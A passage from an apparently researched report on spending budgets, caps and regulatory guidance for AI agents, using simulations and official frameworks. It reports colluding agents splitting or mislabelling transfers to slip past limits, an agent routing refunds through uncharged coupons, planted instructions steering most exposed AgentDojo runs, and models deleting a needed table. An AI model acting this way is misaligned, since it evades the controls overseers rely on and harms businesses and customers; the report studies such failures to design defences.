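| 10 | Within the tolerance | About $120,000 |
| 50 | $600,000 (2.4 times the tolerance) | About $120,000 |
| 200 | $2.4 million (9.7 times) | About $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $12 million (48 times) | About $120,000 |

The $120,000 is 0.48 times the tolerance because of how purchases are priced. The software charges the budget 52 cents for each dollar of purchases, but the company loses only 25 cents on average, so spending the whole budget produces a loss of about 25/52, or 48%, of its size.

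These results come from a simulation, and no company has reported similar ones from a real fleet of agents. The budget's perfect record is also partly due to how Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set the prices. They used the same assumptions that generated the losses, and they acknowledge that this makes the budget look safer than it would with prices estimated from real data. The failure of the separate limits is more convincing because it requires only many agents, one shared reason to buy and no running total.

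Any total budget provides much of the safety. When the agents' actions included both refundable and final payments, a budget based on face value could be as safe as a priced one, but the priced budget let the agents do 1.8 times as much business by value. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times when the types of action carried more similar risks. A retailer whose agent only pays refunds would therefore gain less from elaborate pricing than a company whose agents also sign contracts.

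They also tested an automatic stop, or circuit breaker, that halts all the agents once the observed loss reaches $250,000. The final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance when losses were detected immediately, but 2.2 times when they were detected 50 steps late, which was hardly better than having no stop. An automatic stop is therefore much better suited to trading, where market prices reveal a loss within seconds, than to refunds, where a mistake can take weeks to surface.

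The budget also limited the gains from splitting. In one test, colluding agents broke up a $1.5 million transfer into payments below the $50,000 cap. With only the limits on each agent, the whole sum went through and the loss reached 3.9 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, $459,000 went through however finely the agents split the transfer, because two payments of $20,000 use as much of the budget as one of $40,000. That is still a large theft, and at 52 cents of budget per dollar transferred, it would have used about $239,000 of the $250,000 budget, leaving very little for honest purchases. Restricting each agent to 5% of the budget cut the amount stolen to $200,000.

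### When the price is wrong

The software can guarantee only that the charges stay within the budget. If the charges are too low, actual losses can exceed the tolerance even while the ledger shows charges within the budget.

| What went wrong in the simulation | Runs that exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| The software charged half the correct price | 32% |
| Colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
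| The event that triggered the purchases also cut recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same event, but the software raised its prices five steps later | 39% |

Charging half the correct price lets through twice as many purchases, so the average loss rises to about 96% of the tolerance, and ordinary variation takes many runs over it. Doubling the budget has the same effect, and 33% of runs failed in that test. At four times the correct price, however, the agents carried out only 5% of the business they proposed, by value. A company would soon notice that its agents had almost stopped buying, but it might not notice undercharging until the losses arrived. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend setting prices too high when in doubt.

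The 95% estimate can be too low for rare disasters. Suppose a contract has a 4% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. It loses nothing at least 95% of the time, so its charge against the shared budget is $0, and the agents could sign any number of such contracts. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler mention an alternative, *expected shortfall*, which is the average loss in the worst cases. Over the worst 5% of cases, this contract loses $800,000 on average.

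The colluding agents did the most damage by mislabelling final transfers as refundable, which let them move $1.0 million. The registry is supposed to prevent this by assigning the labels itself, but somebody has to decide what belongs in it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 software tools that agents use into five classes, from actions with nothing to undo to actions that nobody can undo. They could compare 481 of these classifications with ones derived from the descriptions supplied with the tools, and 118 differed. Sufi then reviewed a sample with help from an AI system and rated 148 tools. Only 75 of the ratings matched the original class, while 67 were more severe and six were less severe.

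These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody has established the correct labels. Sufi also helped to write the paper. Some disagreements were about what to count, such as whether a change is still reversible if it sends someone a notification. A company that prices actions by residual loss would have to settle the same questions for every tool its agents use.

A shared shock is the hardest failure to fix because it can happen even when every label is correct and the amounts charged to the budget are right for an ordinary day. If a supplier collapses, for example, many agents may rush to buy elsewhere just as cancelled orders become harder to recover. In the simulation, the company then lost 75 cents on each dollar of purchases, but the software charged the budget only 52 cents. Suppose ordinary purchases have already used $100,000 of a $250,000 budget, at a real cost of about $48,000.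 The remaining $150,000 covers purchases that lose about $216,000, so the company loses about $264,000 in total while the ledger shows $250,000.

Raising the prices during the shock helps only if the software detects the shock almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten steps was no better than doing nothing. If the 1,000 steps represent an eight-hour day, ten steps are less than five minutes.

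### When the budget runs out

A shared budget can also block legitimate work. With the budget set equal to the tolerance, the software let through all the routine purchases before the alert but only 14% of those the alert triggered. The software was meant to limit that rush, but the purchases it allowed used up almost all of the budget, so it then refused routine purchases until the budget refilled. At the retailer, a morning of fraudulent claims could use up the day's $40,000, and honest customers would wait until the next day or join the queue for an employee. An attacker who couldn't steal much might empty the budget just to stop the business from operating.

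Giving each workflow its own smaller budget reduced the problem. When one workflow went out of control, 89% of another workflow's purchases still went through, compared with 48% without separate budgets. Allowing people to approve up to 50 exceptions restored 93% of routine business after the rush, but added $75,000 of risk that somebody had knowingly accepted. This relies on reviewers approving requests carefully, and the requests would arrive when they were busiest.

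Refilling the budget more often would shorten the wait, but it would also help an attacker who spreads transfers out over time. In a test with three budget periods, such an attacker got 72% of the money through. The simulation never returned money to the ledger after a refund, so it may exaggerate the disruption and didn't test the whole cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling.

### Do agents really act together?

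The simulation assumes that one event can make many agents act alike. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public sets of tests. In τ-bench, agents handle customer-service tasks such as exchanging an order. In AgentDojo, they work with files and messages that may contain an attacker's instructions. About 22% of the agents' tool calls had outside effects, such as paying, deleting or sending something.

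When several agents attempted the same τ-bench task, they took the same outside actions far more often than chance would predict. This is expected, because an agent should cancel an order when a customer asks it to. The AgentDojo result is stronger evidence because the agents had different tasks. For 35 planted instructions that each appeared in at least 20 runs, an average of 84% of the runs exposed to the same instruction took the same outside action. The lowest share for any one instruction was 48%.

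A planted instruction could therefore set off many agents at once, as the price alert does in the simulation. But the runs came from tests, not from companies, and they don't show how much money such an event would cost or whether recovery would fall at the same time. The fall in recovery from 75% to 25%, which caused the overspending in 59% of runs, is still an assumption.

### A priced budget against a fixed cap

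Chen tested a priced budget on a smaller problem, closer to the retailer's. A simulated customer-service agent faced five situations: a routine return, a suspicious refund without a return, a small goodwill coupon, a change of address and a request to delete an account. The table gives the share of the agent's actions that the software allowed, weighted by seriousness. The budget is in Chen's own risk units.

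| Control | Share of actions allowed, weighted by seriousness | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Priced budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Priced budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Priced budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Priced budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

The fixed cap held back a quarter of the agent's authority but prevented only 5% of the loss. A budget of 700 allowed slightly more authority than the cap and roughly halved the loss. A budget of 1,000 covered everything the agent tried to do, so it prevented none of the loss. The comparison uses only five invented situations, so it can't establish how large the advantage would be in a real shop. The loss figures also leave out the time employees spend handling what the software holds back, which makes the smaller budgets look cheaper than they are.

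Chen also found a way around the first version of the budget. A single $500 refund carried a charge of 675, so a budget of 500 couldn't cover it. But ten $50 coupons each fell within the cap for small payments, which the software didn't charge for, so the agent could give away the same $500 for nothing. Chen's solution is to add up what each customer receives from the same shop within a rolling window and charge for the total, E:

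charge = 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is $50 or less

The charge for ten coupons is now 1.5 × $450 = 675, the same as for the refund. But if the software charged for them one at a time, the first would be free and each later one would use 75 of the budget, so the agent could still issue seven coupons before the budget ran out. Chen therefore has the software calculate the charge for the whole bundle before it issues any of the coupons. That works when the agent submits all ten together. If a customer asks for one coupon a week, the software can't include later requests in the calculation because their number isn't known yet.

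A budget can also fail suddenly once it is large enough to cover one disastrous action. Chen replayed 360 sequences of actions that three models had proposed for a database. With a budget of 6,250, no run deleted a whole table, and the average loss was $227. With a budget of 6,500, which was just enough to cover a deletion, 53% of runs deleted a table, and the average loss rose to $947. With no limit, the average loss was between $988 and $1,226, depending on the model. A shared budget therefore can't replace the cap on each decision.

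Results also vary with the model. In a live test, Chen asked three models to remove a database table that looked unused but was still needed. With a budget of 500, the software stopped all three in every run. With 6,500, two models deleted the table in all five runs, and the third did so in two. Across two tasks, the models made an average of between 1.0 and 2.4 further risky proposals after the software first refused one. A company that changes its model may need to set the budget again, even if the tasks and prices stay the same.

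### Passing a budget from agent to agent

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. If each new agent started with a full budget, an agent could get around its limit by delegating. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) prevents this by passing on both the limit and the amount already spent. The limit can never rise when a task is delegated, and by default it falls to 70% of its previous value.

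Suppose the retailer's agent has a limit of $1,000 and has spent $300 when it asks a second agent for help. The second agent's limit is $700, and the $300 already counts against it, so it can spend $400. If it spends $100 and then brings in a third agent, the new limit is $490. The first two agents have already spent $400 of it, so the third can spend only $90. An attacker who takes over an agent far down the chain can therefore steal little.

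Muruaga's software has six limits instead of a money limit like this one. They cover the number of handovers, the total potential damage, irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data, combinations of actions across different domains, and computing costs. Muruaga proves that the damage within an agent's reach never grows from one step to the next, provided the software keeps the running count correctly. The software gave the expected answer in all 99 test scenarios, which had chains of two to eight steps. Muruaga wrote both the software and the scenarios, so the tests are good evidence that the code follows its rules but not that the limits would be useful in a company.

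The record of spending lasts for only one session. In one of Muruaga's tests, an attacker split a forbidden combination of actions between two sessions, and the software allowed both halves. If the retailer opened a new session for each complaint, its agent would get a new budget each time, up to 2,000 a day.

Muruaga's proof also concerns a single chain, but agents often delegate to several others at once, and those agents may spend the same money twice. Agents already overspend on computing. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which they spent more on it than their operators intended, with losses sometimes reaching thousands of dollars. The cases come from public reports of problems, so they can't show how common overspending is.

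Khan reproduced the fault by having several agents draw on one budget at the same time. They overspent in all 30 runs with careless code, but never with a simple counter that let only one agent use the budget at a time. Khan also wrote a version that won't compile if a developer accidentally gives two agents the same money. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked just as well. So this part of the problem has a reliable solution, but programmers have to remember to use it.

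Reserving money in advance can also tie up far more than the agents need. Khan's default method set aside four to six times what the agents spent, because nobody knows the length of a model's answer beforehand. A company that spent $500 a day could have $3,000 tied up. More accurate estimates nearly eliminated the excess but added about one to two seconds to each request. The retailer wouldn't have this problem with refunds, since it knows the amount before it pays.

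### What a money budget leaves out

Some harms have no price that the software can look up. If the refund agent sends one customer's home address to another, the shop pays out nothing, so the ledger doesn't change. The harm may also be impossible to undo. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as fully reversible only if the software has a complete record of how things were before, the agent can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting the message restores the mailbox, but the other customer may still know the address.

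Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest that companies may need separate budgets for money, exposed data, service failures and damage to reputation, but they simulated only the money budget. Muruaga instead puts everything on one scale, scoring each resource from 0 to 1. The number of people or systems affected counts for 40% of the score, how hard the effect is to reverse for 40%, and how sensitive the data is for 20%. This at least brings the number of people into the budget, which none of the money limits do. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, a calendar entry gets 0.14 and a customer's personal record 0.72. Six calendar entries would therefore use more of the budget than one exposed customer record, and few customers would accept that comparison.

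A company's budget also cannot account for what other companies' agents are doing. Aldridge and Krawciw illustrate the danger with a simulation of two trading agents that rely partly on the same public signal. Both agents lost money together in 39.2% of periods in calm markets and 79.3% in stressed ones. These figures are limited evidence about shared behaviour, because Aldridge and Krawciw chose the settings to produce them and most of the increase came from the worse market. Each agent's own chance of a loss rose from 60% to 85%, so two independent agents would have lost together in 36% of calm periods and 72% of stressed ones.

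Their payments example is closer to the retailer's situation. Many financial firms pool information about suspected fraudsters, and an error in a shared list could make them all decline the same honest customers on the same day. Those refusals would count as $0 against each firm's budget. Aldridge and Krawciw want firms to disclose which shared lists and suppliers their agents depend on, and how heavily. Supervisors could then see where a single error might spread, but the disclosures wouldn't limit how many people it affected.

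## What do AI laws and official guidance ask for?

Recent official guidance on AI agents recommends limiting single payments but lets each organisation choose the amount. Data protection law applies to decisions that significantly affect a person, regardless of the amount of money involved. Few of these rules add decisions together or count the people affected. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use figures to define a catastrophe, not to cap any decision. DORA and the EU's payment authentication rules add up small items, but neither was written for AI agents.

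### Approval above an unnamed amount

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. It suggests several controls on AI agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. A firm could require approval from one or two people for transactions "above a certain value". It could also deny the agent access to the payment system, so that a person has to make each payment.

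The draft doesn't specify the value above which banks should review transfers, so a bank that reviewed those above $500 and a bank that reviewed only those above $5 million could both follow it. The suggested controls on agents' transactions also include no daily limit and no limit on the number of customers affected.

Requiring two approvals helps only if the second person checks independently. If each reviewer misses 40% of mistakes and their misses are unrelated, 16% of mistakes get past both. If the second reviewer assumes the first has already checked, close to 40% get past both. The draft suggests investigating people who consistently approve an agent's proposals without changing them, and rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions.

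The draft gives a health insurance claim as an example of a decision that might always go to a person for approval, because accuracy matters more than speed. Human approval alone would have changed nothing at Cigna, where a doctor already signed every PxDx refusal. But the draft also expects reviewers to have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

The Board published its final version on 15 October 2026, with stronger recommendations on agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. A trigger could be a sum of money, a new payee or an action that nobody can undo. The last two cover risks that the amount alone would miss, but a regulator would find it harder to judge whether a firm's triggers are sensible than to check a number.

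The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning that agents can change over time, especially if they get new tools or prompts. A retailer that gives its agent the same $200 limit as its staff should therefore reconsider that limit whenever it changes the agent.

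None of this binds a bank, though a bank whose agents have no spending limit might be breaking its own country's rules. When it released the draft, the Financial Stability Board (2026) said it did not intend to set an international standard or impose a prescriptive approach. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes the final version as a toolkit that firms can tailor to their circumstances.

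### Singapore's framework for agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers agents in any industry, so the online retailer could use it. It describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. At the third level, the agent works alone but needs approval at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a "predefined amount".

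Again, the organisation picks the amount. The framework also lists making payments, of any size, among the irreversible actions that may need approval. If the retailer had to approve every payment, its three reviewers could face up to 2,000 refunds a day, and they have time to read about 60.

IMDA suggests two other kinds of limit that might help the retailer. Users can set their own limits within the organisation's, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. The agent can also request approval when something looks unusual. IMDA's example is a delivery route twice as long as the median. The same rule would flag a $300 refund for a lamp that normally costs the shop $45, even though $300 is below the cap.

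IMDA warns that a customer-service agent may offer refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent that protects revenue blocks refunds above a threshold. The customer is then promised a refund that the company won't pay. To avoid this, the first agent has to check the threshold before it offers a refund, not when it sends the payment.

IMDA prefers enforcing limits in software to writing them as instructions in the agent's prompt, and recommends refusing an action by default if the person who should approve it can't be reached. Both fit the practice at Coinbase and Fireblocks. Like *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, IMDA recommends tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject or change an agent's actions.

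One of the company examples in the framework does limit a total. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director caps the combined bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorised terms.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay 200 employees $5,000 each and caps the total payment at 5% above the expected amount, or $1.05 million. If the agent tries to pay everyone twice, the $2 million transfer fails. But if it deducts $300 too much from every salary, the total falls to $940,000, the payment goes through, and all 200 employees are underpaid. A ceiling on money going out can't block a mistake that makes payments too small, even when one decision affects the whole workforce.

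Another company, Dayos, sorts requests to its IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fall in the lowest tier, and the agent handles them without an engineer. The tier depends on the type of request, so it stays the same whether the agent resets ten passwords or 10,000. A reviewer checks a sample afterwards, so Dayos might notice a recurring mistake.

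A single approval can also cover many actions. In Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, a user's approval of a command can last for the whole project, although the software may require approval again if a later command looks suspicious. This spares reviewers repeated prompts, but a company that counts approvals could badly overestimate how much its staff have checked.

### Limits on delegated payments in India

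India has set specific limits on delegated payments, though for people rather than automated systems. UPI, the country's instant payment network, has a feature called UPI Circle that lets an account holder allow someone else to pay from the account. When the National Payments Corporation of India launched it in 2024, a person with full permission to pay could spend up to ₹5,000 at a time and ₹15,000 a month.

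In October 2025 the National Payments Corporation of India announced a trial of agent payments through ChatGPT with OpenAI and the payments company Razorpay. A pair of limits like UPI Circle's would suit an agent well, because the monthly limit holds however fast the agent pays. But the limits would apply to each account holder separately, so a faulty agent serving a million people could still spend up to ₹15 billion in a month, or ₹15,000 per person.

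### Decisions that significantly affect someone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect that person. European regulators treat it as a general ban, with exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

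The law doesn't set an amount of money above which a decision counts as significant. Its introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Refusing a $40 refund would probably not qualify. European regulators' guidelines from 2018 add that a decision with little effect on most people may be significant for someone vulnerable, such as a person in financial difficulty. This addresses a weakness of money limits, which treat a $400 loss the same whoever suffers it.

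The drawback is that the test considers one person at a time. If the retailer wrongly refused $45 refunds to all 3,000 buyers of the faulty lamp, the buyers would lose $135,000 in total, but none of the refusals would count as significant because each would be a small matter for the customer concerned.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling makes it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by leaving the final refusal to someone else. The court also recognised that one score can lead several lenders to refuse someone. But under the ruling, a faulty scoring formula would still produce a separate decision about each person rather than one decision about everyone it scores.

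A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". The 2018 guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If a company sends every refusal to an overworked reviewer, the law may therefore still treat its decisions as automated, even though its records name a person for each one.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with looser rules. They allow most significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it.

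In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller change that would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

Most of these safeguards work only after the decision, and only if the person uses them. They help someone who has lost a job offer or a loan and knows why, but they do less for someone who would need four hours to challenge a $150 refusal. One person's successful challenge also doesn't necessarily help anyone else, as Robodebt showed.

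### Canada's impact levels

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* comes closer to a cap, because it requires a person to make certain decisions. It applies to federal departments, which must complete a questionnaire about each system and publish the results. The answers place the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Expected effect | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
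| I | Little or none, usually reversible and brief | Software |
| II | Moderate, usually reversible and short-term | Software |
| III | High, often hard to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Very high, often irreversible and permanent | A person |

The levels reflect effects on individuals and communities, including effects on their rights, health and economic interests, so a department can take account of how widely a system's effects spread. But the levels don't specify a number of people or a sum of money, and they apply to the system as a whole. A Level II system can make any number of decisions a year without a person approving any of them.

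Suppose a department's software cuts 400,000 people's benefits by $30 a month, and anyone who complains gets the money back quickly. The effect on each person looks moderate and reversible, so the system could stay at Level II. But if only 5% of those with a valid complaint came forward, most of the harm would never be reversed. The rating should therefore depend on how often the department is likely to reverse wrong decisions, as well as on whether it can.

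The table below compares the instruments on four points.

| Instrument | Limit on single decisions | Figure | Counts people | Requires a total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board's draft controls on agents' transactions | Suggests approval above a chosen value | No | No | No |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Suggests approval above a chosen amount | No | No | No |
| India's UPI Circle, as launched | Yes | ₹5,000 per payment | No | ₹15,000 a month |
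| GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts significant automated decisions | No | No | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Requires safeguards for significant automated decisions | No | No | No |
| Canada's Directive | Requires a person to decide at Levels III and IV | No | No, but considers communities | No |

### Warnings about speed and volume

Officials recognise that small decisions can add up, but have mostly responded with advice on monitoring. IMDA warns that agents act so fast that oversight may not detect unauthorised actions before they cause harm. It also warns that people who must continuously approve actions become tired and trust the agent too much, and that a mistake can grow as later steps build on it. For example, if an agent invents a stock figure, later steps may result in orders that are far too large or too small.

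Britain's FCA has raised a similar concern in its research. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal information site, agents can carry out thousands of transactions in seconds, so harm can spread faster than a firm's usual oversight can respond.

IMDA's remedies include rate limits and alerts when an agent uses the same tool too often within a set time. If the retailer allowed 100 refunds an hour, slightly above its normal pace of 83, a runaway loop could no longer issue thousands in a minute. But a fault that stayed within that limit could still pay out $1.2 million in a day at $500 per refund, so the retailer would also need a limit on the total paid out.

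IMDA also advises organisations to introduce agents gradually. If the retailer gave a new version to 5% of its customers first, a fault would affect about 100 refund decisions a day instead of 2,000. This limits the number of people affected without setting an explicit cap, but only until the company extends the new version to everyone.

IMDA's advice to review each change to an agent is useful for the same reason. Major changes, such as a new model, may need a full review. This fits the idea of treating a change to a rule as one decision about everyone it affects. However, IMDA includes "prompt refinements" among the minor changes that may need only a lighter review, and changing one sentence in the refund agent's prompt could alter the returns policy for every customer. The retailer would do better to base the depth of review on how many past refunds the new wording would have changed.

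A cumulative limit also creates a legal problem. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month. UK payment providers are generally liable for unauthorised transactions, but this user has authorised the monthly budget and not the individual payments. If the agent spends £90 on the wrong thing, it's unclear who should bear the loss. Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators may divide authorisation into stages, beginning with the user's permission for the agent to act within set limits.

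Limits inside one company can't prevent many companies' agents from making the same mistake. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes remarks about market simulations that test which features of agents cause herding, where they all buy or sell together. The remarks also raise the possibility of a market-wide switch, which no firm could impose alone, to limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a crash.

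### Who should choose the figure?

There are good reasons to let each organisation set its own limit. A $500 cap may suit a furniture shop, but $50 would probably be enough for a grocer, and a payroll agent has to move far more. The Financial Stability Board recommends stronger controls for large, complex and highly connected firms than for small ones, but a single figure in law would apply equally to both.

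A legal limit stated only in money would address only part of the risk, because it would not account for whether an action can be undone. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, Britain's Mills Review, a report on AI in retail financial services, expects firms to automate more of the tasks that are easy to reverse and to apply stronger controls to high-value actions.

Organisations can revise their own figures quickly too. Terminal 3 resets its payroll ceiling every month, whereas the US threshold for reporting cash hasn't changed in decades. Fraudsters can also use a published figure to decide how much to ask for.

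But if each firm chooses its own figure and keeps it private, outsiders can't compare them. A regulator that found one bank reviewing AI agents' transfers above $1,000 and a similar bank reviewing only those above $1 million could ask why the figures differ. Wording such as "a certain value" is also hard to enforce, because almost any figure satisfies it.

The strongest case for a legal figure concerns losses that fall on other people. Let *s* be the share of a loss that the organisation itself bears. An organisation that considers only its own costs will start reviewing decisions at

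threshold = r / (p · d · s)

where r, p and d are the review cost, the error rate and the share of mistakes caught, as before. The retailer's $200 threshold for refusals assumes that it counts everything its customers lose. If it bears only a tenth of that loss, through appeals and lost business, its own threshold is $2,000. If it bears none, it has no financial reason to review a refusal of any size.

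This suggests different rules for different losses. A retailer that overpays refunds loses its own money, so it can reasonably choose its own cap. For wrongful refusals, a regulator might set a maximum threshold, or require the company to include customers' losses in its calculation and show that calculation. The second option lets the company adjust the figure, but the company could understate its error rate, so the regulator would need to check a sample of refusals.

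The US market access rule offers a compromise. It requires firms to limit both single orders and totals, but lets each firm choose the figures. A similar rule for AI agents could require every company above a certain size to limit both single decisions and their cumulative total, record how it chose the limits, and tell its regulator how often its agents reached them. Regulators could then compare companies without having to find one number that suits them all.

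Such a rule would also have to ensure that the limits work, unlike Knight Capital's $2 million account limit. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, includes trying actions that the controls should forbid, before the agent is put into use, to see whether they go through. This simple test would expose a failure like Knight Capital's.
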